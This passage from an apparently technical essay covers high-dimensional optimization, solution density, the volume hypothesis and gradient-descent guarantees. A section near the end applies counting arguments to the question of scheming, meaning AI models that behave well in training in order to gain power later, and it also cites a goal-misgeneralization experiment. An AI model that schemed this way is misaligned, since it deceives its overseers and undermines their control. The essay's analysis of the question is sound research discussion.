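Caflisch and colleagues also showed how to reduce the effective dimension by generating the points of each random path in a different order. The obvious order is month by month. A Brownian bridge instead uses the first random number for the final month, the second for the middle month, and later ones to fill in progressively finer detail. In a simplified case, the average level of a random walk over 360 months, the first 283 random numbers are needed to account for 99 percent of the variance in month order, but only the first six are needed with a Brownian bridge. The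 ambient dimension is still 360 and the distribution of paths is the same, so the truncation dimension depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

### The revision in Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting when each trial takes a lot of time or resources, as in engineering simulations. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses the model to choose the next one. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby settings give similar results. Its length scale, ℓ, determines what counts as nearby. In a common version, the assumed correlation between the results at two settings a distance r apart is exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)).

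*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) traced the failures of standard Bayesian optimization in high dimensions largely to the length scale, ℓ, which sets how quickly the assumed correlation between results falls with distance. For years, most researchers had believed that the method failed beyond about 20 variables because of the curse of dimensionality. Random points in a d-dimensional unit cube are about √(d/6) apart, so with ℓ fixed at 0.5 the assumed correlation between their results is about e^(−d/3), which is 0.37 in three dimensions and 0.0003 in 24. Hvarfner and colleagues found that in 24 dimensions, even 5,000 evenly spread trials left the model almost the same as one that treats every result as independent. Such a model can't use past trials to predict the result at a new setting unless that setting is very close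 to one already tried.

Their remedy was to make the expected length scale grow like √d, which keeps the correlation between random points roughly constant. With this change, the standard method gave the best results on three of five demanding tasks, including one with 6,392 variables. The change assumes a simpler function, so it works when that assumption is reasonable. The lower bounds for arbitrary smooth functions still hold.

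Xu and colleagues independently found a related numerical problem. Software usually starts with guessed length scales and adjusts them by following a gradient. If the guesses are too short for the number of dimensions, the gradient becomes too small for the computer to register, and the length scales never change. Starting with longer length scales mostly fixed this. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, then matched the best methods by starting the length scales at a value proportional to √d, without Hvarfner's assumption about which length scales are likely.

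They also questioned the test problems. On a car-design task with 124 variables, the best solutions set all but about 31 variables to one end of their range. On a task with 180 variables, all but about 69 were at one end. A variable like this may still matter, but its best value is easy to find because the search only has to find which end is better. These tasks are therefore easier than their number of variables suggests.

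In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) went further and replaced the usual model with a nearly linear one. An ordinary linear model keeps choosing points at the edge of the search space, so they first mapped the space onto a sphere. Their model matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to 6,392 variables and 1,000 trials, too few in the largest task to estimate even one slope per variable. It usually predicted worse than a standard Gaussian process on randomly chosen points, but about equally well on the points the search chose. This is probably because the search stays in a small region where the function is close to linear, although the researchers consider the question open. If so, these methods are good at finding improvements, but not necessarily the best point in the whole space.

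Tests in 2026 found functions on which the revised method does much worse, mostly rugged ones with many separate valleys. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports average errors on one ten-dimensional function of 17.0 for the revised method and 2.1 for a mixture of several Gaussian processes. *Global Optimization of Beam Profiles for Suppressing the Bump-On-Tail Instability* (2026) compared Bayesian optimization with an evolutionary search on a plasma-physics problem. Bayesian optimization eventually matched the evolutionary search when there were two parameters, but did far worse when there were six. The paper concludes that Bayesian optimization scales badly with dimension because its model can't capture the roughness of the landscape. Six parameters is few enough that roughness seems a more likely cause than dimension alone,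 though each comparison used at most five runs.

In *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, Tang and Paulson (2026) restricted the search to a box around the best point so far and made the length scale shrink along with the box. This worked better than both the revised method and the linear one on rugged functions of 50 and 100 variables, and on a 60-variable task of planning a rover's path. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) found that adding a box to the revised method made no difference, but they did not test a version that tied the length scale to the size of the box. The two results are compatible, because Tang and Paulson also saw little benefit from the box until they made that change.

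*BO-Arena* compares six methods on six problems with 60 to 6,392 variables. It finds no compelling evidence that more complex models do better than a well-implemented Gaussian process, and warns that several earlier comparisons used weak or incorrect versions of the standard method. But a different method did best on each of three artificial functions. So there is good evidence that a poor choice of length scale caused many of the failures, but no method is best for every kind of function.

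A rough function is hard to optimize even in two dimensions. Papenmeier and colleagues generated one with a length scale of 0.025 and gave the model the correct length scale. After 100 trials, the search had not found the function's lowest point. The unit square contains 1,600 cells 0.025 wide, so 100 trials could not have covered it.

### Structure that is hard to find

A method can benefit from any of these structures only if it can find them, and the search is sometimes exponentially hard. Suppose each input is a list of 100 random values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of ten of them. This function, called a parity function, has an effective dimension of only ten, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten coordinates out of 100.

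Very few examples are needed to identify the right ten coordinates. A wrong choice has a 50% chance of matching each label, so after 50 examples probably no wrong choice fits them all. The difficulty is computational, because a partly correct choice doesn't help the search. Someone who has found nine of the ten coordinates still predicts the label no better than a coin flip, and so can't tell that they are close.

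Gradient descent has trouble for the same reason. It improves a model by following small correlations between the inputs and the label, and here every group of fewer than ten coordinates has zero correlation with the label. For a parity of k coordinates, the known guarantees for gradient descent require a number of steps that grows like d to a power proportional to k. If the labels are exact, a different method easily solves the problem as a system of linear equations in which each variable is 0 or 1. That method fails when the labels contain a little random noise, and some cryptographic systems rely on the noisy problem being hard.

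Intermediate results would make parity easy to learn. Suppose each example also gives the value of the first relevant coordinate, then the product of the first two, then of the first three, and so on up to ten. Each step then requires choosing one coordinate from at most 100, so the whole search involves fewer than 1,000 candidates. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that this is why language models reason better when they write out intermediate steps. They also cite staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, whose own terms provide the hints. The first term reveals x₁, which makes x₂ easier to find, and then x₃.

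The existence of a compact network for a function does not imply that training can find it. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time method can learn, from examples alone, every function that a small circuit computes. All of these functions are compositionally sparse, so compact networks for them exist.

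The difficulty of learning a function can vary with its shape even when the effective dimension is one, as in single-index models. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the label is g(z), where z is the component of the input along a hidden direction. We can write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. The first few after the constant are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent, p, is the degree of the lowest-degree nonconstant polynomial that appears in the sum.

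A random starting direction in d dimensions has a cosine of only about 1/√d with the hidden direction. The part of the gradient that points towards the hidden direction is proportional to this cosine to the power p − 1. In 10,000 dimensions the cosine is about 0.01, so this part is multiplied by 1 for p = 1 but by 0.0001 for p = 3. Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues proved in 2021 that gradient descent that uses each example once needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d for p = 1 and to d^(p−1) for p of 3 or more, apart from logarithmic factors. In 10,000 dimensions, that is about 10^4 examples for p = 1, 10^8 for p = 3 and 10^12 for p = 4.

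These numbers grow polynomially with d for a fixed p, and they apply to one way of training. If g(z) = z³ − 3z, a learner can square the labels first. The squared labels contain a multiple of z² − 1, which makes the hidden direction much easier to find. Danhofer and colleagues note that reusing examples can also greatly reduce the number needed, because repeated steps on the same data can have an effect similar to squaring. Squaring does not help with parity, because the square of every label is 1.

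### Rust's randomized method

A method can also appear to avoid the curse because its assumptions have already removed most of the dimensions. In 1997 the economist John Rust proposed a randomized version of dynamic programming that replaces Bellman's grid with a random sample of states. It estimates an action's value by averaging the values of the sampled states, weighted by how likely each is to come next. Rust proved that for a certain class of problems, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

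Bray (2022) showed in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”* that this class is very limited. All but a vanishingly small fraction of the state variables must behave almost like independent uniform noise, so their next values barely depend on the current state or the chosen action.

Suppose each of 100 state variables has memory, in that it always stays in the half of its range where it started. The next state must then lie in the same one of 2^100 sub-cubes as the current state. A random sample of any practical size will almost certainly contain no other state from that sub-cube, so averaging over the sample gives no useful estimate. If only k of the variables behave like this and the rest are noise, there are 2^k sub-cubes to sample. With 1,024 variables and k = 10, a few thousand states would be enough.

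Choosing a better sampling distribution doesn't remove the restriction. In an online appendix, *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density*, Bray shows that the method avoids exponential growth only if the number of variables that depend meaningfully on the past grows at most in proportion to log d.

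## How rare good parameter settings are

Even with enough examples to identify the right function, a search still has to find weights that produce it. A large model has an enormous number of possible settings, but how long a search takes, if it can stop at the first success, depends on the fraction that work.

### The cost of blind search

Blind search draws settings independently from a reference distribution and tests each one. Let p be the solution density, the probability that a draw meets the target. The first success comes at draw t with probability (1 − p)^(t−1)·p, and the average t is 1/p. If p is small, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent within 1/p draws and about 95 percent within 3/p draws.

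The number of draws a blind search needs depends on the fraction of settings that are good enough, not on the number of dimensions. If a model has a billion weights and one setting in a thousand is good enough, blind search takes about 1,000 draws. A lock with a single dial of 10^12 positions, only one of which opens it, takes about 10^12 random tries. A lock with twelve dials of ten digits each takes the same number, although it has twelve dimensions instead of one.

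Each draw takes more computation in a larger model, but only roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The number of dimensions can also change p, just as it changes the chance that every coordinate of a random point in the unit cube exceeds one half.

### A search among random proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid, so there are 20^80, or about 10^104, possible chains of length 80. In 2001 the biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about 6 × 10^12 proteins with 80 random positions each and looked for any that bind ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They passed the proteins over ATP attached to a solid material, kept the ones that stuck, copied them and repeated these steps.

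Their collection contained only about one in 10^91 of the possible sequences, but they found four unrelated families of proteins that bind ATP. Allowing for losses along the way, they estimated that about one random sequence in 10^11 binds ATP. The search succeeded because the collection held 6 × 10^12 sequences, more than the 10^11 needed on average to find one that binds ATP, and the total of 10^104 possible sequences didn't affect the result.

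Binding ATP is a modest target, and a smaller fraction of sequences would meet a stricter one. Unlike many natural proteins, an improved descendant of these proteins called 18-19 stays folded and dissolved only in plenty of free ATP. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* describes a further round of selection for variants that keep binding ATP as the concentration of a protein-unfolding chemical rises.

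The blogger SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, describes a creationist argument that starts from the same kind of count. It says that only a vanishing fraction of possible proteins work, and concludes that nothing could find them at random. One in 10^11 is indeed a tiny fraction, but it is within reach of a laboratory that can test trillions of proteins at once. (Evolution also keeps and modifies what already works, so it isn't a blind search.)

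### Where the density comes from

Suppose a good setting has to meet k independent conditions, and a random draw meets each with probability 0.01. The probability p that a draw meets all of them is then 0.01^k, which is one in a million for three conditions and one in 10^20 for ten. For a given k, p is the same whether the model has a hundred weights or a hundred billion.

Extra weights make the search harder if they add conditions, but they can also make it easier. If a network needs one unit that detects an edge, and each random unit has a 1 percent chance of doing so, a network with 100 random units has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. The rest of the network still has to use that unit, which may be a further condition.

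Real conditions are rarely independent. Someone who labels 16 pictures by flipping a coin gets them all right about once in 65,536 attempts. A random network that tends to give similar pictures the same label can succeed much more often. If the pictures belong to two classes, a network that gives them all the same label never succeeds.

### Solution sets and their volume

We can also describe the good settings by the equations they satisfy. Each independent equation usually removes one dimension, so a model with a billion weights and a million equations has a solution set of 999 million dimensions. Despite its many dimensions, this set has zero volume, just as a sheet of zero thickness does, so we have to allow some error to get a positive probability. If a random setting satisfies each equation closely enough with probability 0.01, independently of the others, then the probability p that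 it satisfies all of them closely enough is one in 10^2,000,000.

The volume also depends on how fast the loss rises with distance from the solutions. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The table gives the probability that the loss is below a threshold for four loss functions.

| Loss | Exact solutions | Dimension of the solution set | Loss below 10^-4 | Loss below 10^-8 | Exponent λ |
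|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a point | 0 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% | 1 |
| w₁² | a line | 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | two crossing lines | 1 | 5.6% | 0.10% | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | a line | 1 | 10% | 1% | 1/4 |

The losses w₁² and w₁⁴ are both minimized on the line w₁ = 0, but a randomly drawn parameter setting is ten times as likely to have a loss below 10^-4 under w₁⁴, because w₁⁴ is flatter near that line.

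Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes this difference with an exponent, λ. Let V(c) be the volume of the region near a minimum where the loss is within c of its lowest value. As c shrinks, V(c) shrinks like c^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/c), as for the crossing lines. If the loss curves upwards in all N directions, the region is roughly an ellipsoid whose widths are proportional to √c, so V(c) is proportional to c^(N/2) and λ is N/2. Neural networks have many directions in which the loss is flat or nearly flat, so their λ is smaller.

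The exponent λ, also called the learning coefficient, matters for prediction as well as for search. Watanabe proved that under fairly general conditions, a learner that averages over all weight settings, counting those that fit better more heavily, has an expected excess error of about λ/n after n examples. A model with a billion weights can therefore have as little expected excess error as a much smaller one. However, λ describes how the volume changes as c goes to zero, and two regions with the same λ can differ greatly in volume at any particular c.

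For many networks, the total volume of good settings is infinite under a uniform measure over all possible weights. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so in a ReLU network we can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing any output. Repeating this makes the first layer's weights as large as we like. A Gaussian reference distribution makes the volume finite, but we have to choose its width. The post *Hessian and Basin volume* points out that the width could match the size of the weights at the start of training or their expected size at the end, and it isn't clear which is right.

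### The odds of drawing a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) asked how likely it is that weights drawn at random from the distribution used to start training would land near the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. A draw counts if its predictions, and those of every network on the straight line between it and the trained model, differ from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats on average. A nat is a unit for differences between probability distributions. They estimate the probability at about one in 10^360,000,000.

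Scherlis and Belrose got this number by starting at the trained weights and moving in random directions, each time until the predictions changed too much. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to this distance raised to the power n, averaged over all directions. With 31 million dimensions, a direction that reaches 1 percent further counts for about 10^134,000 times as much, so the few directions that reach furthest largely determine the average, and a random sample almost certainly misses them. Scherlis and Belrose say that the simple version of the method usually gives a volume millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improved it by using information from training to favor flatter directions, but it is still unclear how accurate the estimate is.

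The estimate works out to a factor of about 10^12 per weight, but a 32-bit number can take only about 4 billion values. Either many of the trained weights have values that were very unlikely under the starting distribution, or the estimate greatly exaggerates how rare the network is.

The figure is also for one neighbourhood, while a blind search could stop at any language model of similar quality. Some of the others are easy to count. Reordering the units in a layer of 1,000 units gives about 10^2,567 equivalent networks, which hardly affects an exponent of 360 million. There may be far more networks that do equally well in other ways, and nobody knows their total volume. Still, it seems safe to say that nobody will find a language model by drawing all its weights at random. (Drawing changes to the weights of a model that already works uses a different reference distribution, with a very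 different solution density.)

### Guessing the weights of small networks

Guessing works surprisingly well for some small networks. *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) showed that random guessing could solve several test problems faster than the algorithms those problems were supposed to promote. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, studied this further with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time using the same weights throughout. They repeatedly drew all the weights uniformly between −100 and 100 until a network correctly classified 100 training sequences, each 500 to 600 steps long.

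In the easiest problem, a network has to remember one bit from the start of a noisy sequence. Guessing the network's parameters at random took six tries on average, compared with 1,600 for earlier methods. There are three parameters, and getting their signs right is almost enough to solve the problem, so a random guess succeeds about one time in eight.

Another problem was to tell whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of 1s. One design with ten hidden units took about 250 guesses to solve it. This is easier than learning the parity functions in the previous section, where the learner had to find ten relevant coordinates among a hundred. Here every step is relevant, and the network only has to switch between two states whenever it reads a 1.

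Larger networks sometimes needed fewer guesses. On a version of the memory problem, a network with ten hidden units took 718 guesses, while one with a single hidden unit took 1,247. On one problem based on a simple grammar, though, the larger network took 17,953 guesses and a smaller one took 1,511. Adding noise to the parity problem raised the number of guesses from about 2,900 to 41,400, probably because fewer weight settings are robust to noise.

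Schmidhuber and colleagues proposed guessing as a check on test problems, not as a way to train networks. A problem that guessing can solve has a high density of solutions, so solving it is little evidence that a learning algorithm is good. They expected realistic tasks to need too many weights, or weights that are too precise, for guessing to work.

In each of these experiments, the first network to fit the training sequences also classified at least 99 percent of new sequences correctly. Guessing does not select for networks that generalize, so nearly all the fitting networks in the sampled region must have generalized.

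### What most fitting networks do

Martinetz and Martinetz (2022), in *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?*, give a reason why such networks could generalize. A classifier that errs on a fraction e of all cases fits n random training examples with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls faster for bad classifiers than for good ones as n grows. They prove that, under certain conditions, among the parameter settings that fit every training example, the fraction with an error above a given level shrinks exponentially with n. The result depends on how errors are distributed among all the settings, and the number of weights need not matter.

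Suppose one setting in a million has an error of 1 percent, one in a thousand has an error of 20 percent, and the rest are no better than a coin flip.

| Training examples | Fitting settings with 1% error | With 20% error | With 50% error | Average draws to find one that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 |
| 16 | 2% | 64% | 34% | 23,000 |
| 30 | 37% | 63% | 0.05% | 505,000 |
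| 60 | 99.7% | 0.3% | almost none | 1.8 million |

Good settings make up the same share of the whole space in every row, but more examples rule out more of the bad ones. How hard it is to find a setting that fits is a separate question from whether that setting will generalize. With 60 examples, finding a setting that fits takes nearly two million draws, but almost any we find will be good.

If one in 10^3,000 settings is good, instead of one in a million, about 10,000 examples are enough to eliminate the settings whose answers are no better than coin flips. That is a modest number, although finding a fitting setting by blind search would be impossible. So good settings can be extremely rare and still make up nearly all of the settings that fit the examples.

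Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a reason to think the share isn't even smaller for ReLU networks whose weights come from a bounded interval. They assume that a small network of width w and depth d can compute the right function, and ask how many settings of a larger network, of width W and depth D, compute nearly the same function. We can copy the small network into part of the large one and give each remaining unit a bias so negative that it always outputs zero. The weights leading out of those units can then take any value. The copied weights can also vary slightly, so the set of good settings has positive volume.

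Madhow and Wang prove that a random setting that fits n examples has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has about ten million weights. If a network of width 10 is enough, wWD is only 100,000, so the bound can be much smaller than the number of weights suggests. The bound holds for every small network that would work, so nobody needs to know which is smallest. They also prove a version that allows some wrong training labels, though with a larger error. But the bound grows with W, so it does not imply that making a network ever wider is harmless.

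Most ways to label new data are inaccurate, so something about neural networks must favor functions that generalize. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) argue that common types of network with random weights mostly compute simple functions. When they designed an "unbiased learner" without this bias toward simplicity, random settings that fitted the training data no longer generalized well.

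### Volume or optimizer

If most settings that fit the training data also generalize, how training finds one may matter little. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by drawing the weights of small image classifiers at random until they got a network that labelled every training picture correctly. With few training pictures, these networks did about as well on new pictures as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. They proposed what is now called the volume hypothesis, that settings which generalize well occupy much more of parameter space than settings which fit the training data but generalize poorly.

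Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang and colleagues' comparison had started gradient descent from unusually large weights, which made it nearly stop as soon as it fitted the training data. With 16 training pictures of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from these weights reached 83.6 percent accuracy on new pictures, and guessing reached 82.8 percent. With a standard starting distribution, gradient descent reached 96.3 percent and guessing stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks found by guessing, and nearly all of them improved. The best networks must therefore be a small part of those that fit the training data, at least with so few examples.

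Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Widening them barely changed the chance that a random network fits the training data, which is direct evidence that p need not fall as weights are added. Extra width improved the accuracy of gradient descent but not of guessing. Making the networks deeper lowered both the chance of a fit and the accuracy of guessing.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the volume hypothesis can fail completely. The task is to recover a low-rank table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. In a rank-one table, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row. The model represents the table as a product of matrices, and guessing means drawing their entries at random until the product matches the known sums. If the matrices are very wide, each entry of the product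 is a sum of many random terms, so the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Matching the known sums then gives no information about the rest of the table, so guessing does no better than ignoring the data. Gradient descent from small weights provably recovers the table in some of these cases.

Depth has the opposite effect in this model. A normalized product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the true table also has rank one, nearly every guess that fits the data is accurate. Peleg and Hein found that depth makes guessing less accurate on images, which suggests that depth helps only when the functions it favors resemble the target. The theorem about width is also compatible with Madhow and Wang's result, because their bound becomes useless if W grows without limit while n stays fixed.

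Other evidence suggests that volume does influence what gradient descent finds. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks in each experiment and counted how often each function appeared. These frequencies were close to the estimated probabilities of getting the same functions by random sampling. Peleg and Hein object that the estimates assume infinitely wide networks.

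Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on other pictures. It had a smaller local volume than a normally trained network, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the same pattern, and also compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 600 of them, and it generalizes much better than a network trained on those 600 alone. But when they measured volumes using only the 600 digits, the network trained on all 60,000 had a much smaller volume than the other. With more data, both volumes shrink, but the worse network's shrinks faster.

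We would expect this from the table of fitting settings, where mediocre settings dominate until there are enough examples to eliminate them. A large volume helps explain why training finds a particular kind of network, but with little data that network may be poor. Fan and colleagues also found exceptions in two artificial tasks, where the networks that training found had smaller volumes than the better ones. They suggest that training may find these smaller-volume networks because there are many more of them.

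*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) calls the experiments on this question "seemingly contradictory". Some of the disagreement probably comes from the different settings, since most guessing experiments use at most a few dozen examples. The results for 16 digits may not extend to large models, but in small models both volume and the optimizer clearly matter.

### Counting arguments about scheming

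In a counting argument, we conclude that an outcome is likely because there are many ways for it to happen. According to the essay *counting arguments in ai safety*, the general form is that if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed an argument of this kind about advanced AI systems. He used "schemer" to mean a model that behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. In the strict version of the argument, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, while a model that isn't a schemer needs goals of a much narrower kind. Most goals that lead to good behavior in training would then belong to schemers, so training would probably produce one. Carlsmith relied more on a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways for a schemer to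 do well in training, so the possibility that training produces one deserves substantial weight unless something about training makes it unlikely.

The strict version starts by counting goals, but the count depends on how we describe them. If making red paperclips and making blue ones are two goals, then helping with chemistry and helping with history could be two goals as well. Both lists can go on forever, so it isn't clear that either is longer.

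The argument also assumes that a schemer would do well in training. To do so, the model must understand its situation, care about what happens after training, and correctly judge that behaving well now will help it later. Carlsmith treats these conditions as ones that may or may not hold. If they do, training performance can't distinguish a schemer from a model with good motives.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) mainly dispute the step from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer". They argue that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. There are 2^1000 ways to label 1,000 new pictures with yes or no, and only about one in 10^161 of them gets at least 90 percent right. A network could fit its training data perfectly and still produce any of these labellings, but trained networks often get more than 90 percent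 right. The reasoning fails because it treats every labelling as equally likely, when the architecture and the optimizer make some far more likely than others. Belrose and Pope think that counting goals makes the same mistake.

Some of the replies accepted this objection to the strict version, since a uniform distribution over goals is a poor model of training, but disagreed about how much evidence the looser version provides. Another reply was that overfitting used to be a serious problem, and researchers overcame it by looking for methods that avoid it. If so, today's networks are weak evidence about what to expect before anyone has found methods that prevent scheming. This is partly right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the guessing experiments found networks that generalize fairly well without any optimizer.

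The comparison with overfitting also has a more basic limitation. An overfitted network makes mistakes on new examples like those in its training set, so adding examples rules it out, as in the table of fitting settings. A schemer makes no such mistakes during training, so e in the formula (1 − e)^n is zero for both schemers and well-motivated models, and more examples of the same kind don't change the ratio between them. Results about how well networks generalize to similar data therefore don't show that schemers are rare.

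That ratio depends on the reference distribution. Suppose there are a million kinds of schemer for every kind of well-motivated model, and that a schemer's weights must meet some extra conditions, such as those for planning around its training, each with probability 0.01. With two extra conditions, each kind of schemer has a ten-thousandth of the volume of each kind of well-motivated model, so schemers are 100 times as common. With the same million kinds but five extra conditions, schemers are 10,000 times rarer. Someone who thinks good motives are harder to specify than an arbitrary goal would put the extra conditions on the well-motivated models instead, and get a still higher share of schemers.

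Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied a simpler kind of misdirected goal by training an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Several goals fitted the training data, and training produced an unintended one, as people worried about scheming would expect. But it was a simple goal closely connected to the task, not one that looked randomly chosen from all the goals that fit.

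Gradient descent does not select fitting networks in proportion to their volume, so even an accurate measurement of volumes would not settle how likely training is to produce schemers. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, gradient descent favored networks that are rare among random fits. It could similarly favor or disfavor schemers, and we cannot determine which by counting goals or measuring volume.

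## Searching a parameter space by following gradients

Gradient descent uses what it measures at one point to choose the next, so it can quickly reach regions that random draws would almost never hit. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and its loss is the sum of their squares. Only one random draw in 10^1000 would put every weight within 0.1 of zero. The slope of the loss for each weight is twice that weight, so subtracting 0.05 times the slope at each step shrinks every weight by 10 percent. After 22 steps, all the weights are within 0.1 of zero, whether there are 1,000 of them or a billion.

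Backpropagation, the standard method of calculating the gradient, takes only a few times as long as evaluating the loss once. The loss in this example is convex, but neural networks have much more complicated loss landscapes.

### What gradients can guarantee

Suppose all we know about a function on the n-dimensional unit cube is that it is Lipschitz, meaning its value changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. In the lecture slides *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, Nesterov (2012) proves that finding a point whose value is within ε of the minimum can take at least (L/2ε)^n evaluations. If L is 1 and ε is 0.1, this bound is about ten million evaluations in ten dimensions and 10^70 in a hundred.

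The proof relies on a possible dip in an unexplored cell, much as the proof of Stone's rate relies on a bump. If we cut the cube into p^n equal cells and evaluate the function at fewer than p^n points, at least one cell goes unexplored. Even if every evaluation returns zero, the function could still dip to −L/(2p) at the center of that cell. So in the worst case, no method does better than evaluating the function on a grid.

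Gradients don't help, because the function can be flat at every point we evaluate. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites a similar bound for smoother functions. If the first p derivatives are Lipschitz, finding the minimum to within ε still takes on the order of (1/ε)^(d/p) evaluations in d dimensions, even if each evaluation returns every derivative.

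Knowing the Lipschitz constant L helps less as the dimension rises. The LIPO family of search methods draws random points but evaluates the function only at those where the Lipschitz limit allows an improvement. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) prove in *LIPO+* that these methods quickly become equivalent to pure random search as dimensions are added. Each evaluation can rule out only a limited neighbourhood, which is a tiny part of a high-dimensional cube.

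Gradient descent has a much better guarantee for the easier goal of reaching a point where the slope is small. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L₁ times the distance moved, and the starting loss is at most Δ above the lowest possible value. Carmon and colleagues note that gradient descent then reaches a slope of at most ε within 2L₁Δ/ε² steps. With L₁ and Δ both equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01, that is 20,000 steps.

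This is because, with a step size of 1/L₁, each step from a point with slope s lowers the loss by at least s²/(2L₁). If the slope is above ε, the step lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2L₁). The loss can fall by at most Δ in total, so there can be at most 2L₁Δ/ε² such steps. This limit doesn't depend directly on the number of dimensions, although L₁ and Δ may grow as a model gets larger.

Carmon and colleagues also prove that when there are enough dimensions, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for all such functions. In two dimensions, a grid method needs only about 1/ε evaluations, so gradient descent has an advantage only in high dimensions.

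The guarantee also requires a smooth function, but the loss of a ReLU network has kinks. For functions with kinks, researchers use a weaker goal, which a randomized method can reach in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the dimension. Tian and So (2022) prove in *No Dimension-Free Deterministic Algorithm Computes Approximate Stationarities of Lipschitzians* that no deterministic method can do this.

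A small slope doesn't imply a low loss. If gradient descent starts on the flat part of Nesterov's function, the slope is zero, so the search ends immediately without finding the dip. The two guarantees are therefore compatible. For a few problems, such as some ways of filling in missing entries of a table, mathematicians have proved that every point where gradient descent is likely to stop is close to the best possible, but no one has proved this for neural networks in general.

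### Do local minima disappear?

A local minimum is a point that no small change can improve. One popular explanation for why gradient descent works is that local minima hardly exist in high dimensions, because at least one of the billions of directions must lead downhill.

This argument is incomplete. Wherever the gradient isn't zero, some direction leads downhill, even in one dimension. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so the loss has no slope in any direction, however many dimensions there are. Whether we can still go down usually depends on the curvature.

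The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. Where the gradient is zero, the point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, like the middle of a mountain pass, and the loss falls along the directions with negative curvature. If each sign were an independent coin flip, the chance that all d are positive would be 2^(−d), or about 10^(−30) in a hundred dimensions.

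But the signs of the eigenvalues are not independent. In *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, Dean and Majumdar calculate the probability that a random symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries has only positive eigenvalues. For large d it is about exp(−0.275d²), which is roughly 10^(−1,200) in a hundred dimensions. This is much smaller than the coin-flip estimate because the eigenvalues of such a matrix tend to stay apart, so they are less likely to all fall on one side of zero.

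*Hessian eigenvalue distribution in a random Gaussian landscape* (2017) cites a calculation by Alan Bray and David Dean in which the chance that a stationary point of such a landscape is a minimum is about e^(−d) when the number of dimensions, d, is large. A correction fitted in the same paper gives about 10^(−36) for a hundred dimensions. The probability depends heavily on which random model is used, and none of these models is a neural network.

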